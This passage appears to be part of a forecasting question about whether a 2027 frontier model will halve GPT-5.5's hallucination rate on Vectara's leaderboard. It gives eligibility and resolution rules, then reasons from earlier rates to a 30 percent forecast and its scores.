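- The model must come from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, with its first public release in 2027.
- Its score on Epoch's ability index must be at least as high as GPT-5.5's on the same day. This rules out small models that do well by writing very little.
- It must have summarized at least 95 percent of the articles.
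- If Vectara lists a model at several settings, only the one with the most reasoning counts.
- Both rates must come from the same table, as printed, even if Vectara has changed its articles or judge.
- If the table lists GPT-5.5 but no model that meets these conditions, the answer is no.
- If GPT-5.5 is missing or the page is offline, the latest archived table from 2027 that lists GPT-5.5 decides. If there is none, the question is void.

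GPT-5.5 had a 9.3 percent rate in May 2026, so if Vectara kept the same test, a new model would need 4.6 percent or less for the answer to be yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had already reached 3.3 percent in late 2025, so that level is possible. But it was a small model, and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 12.0 percent. A new judge with more false alarms would also make a yes less likely, because false alarms raise both rates and bring them closer together. A forecast of 30 percent will score 0.49 if the answer is yes and 0.09 if it is no.
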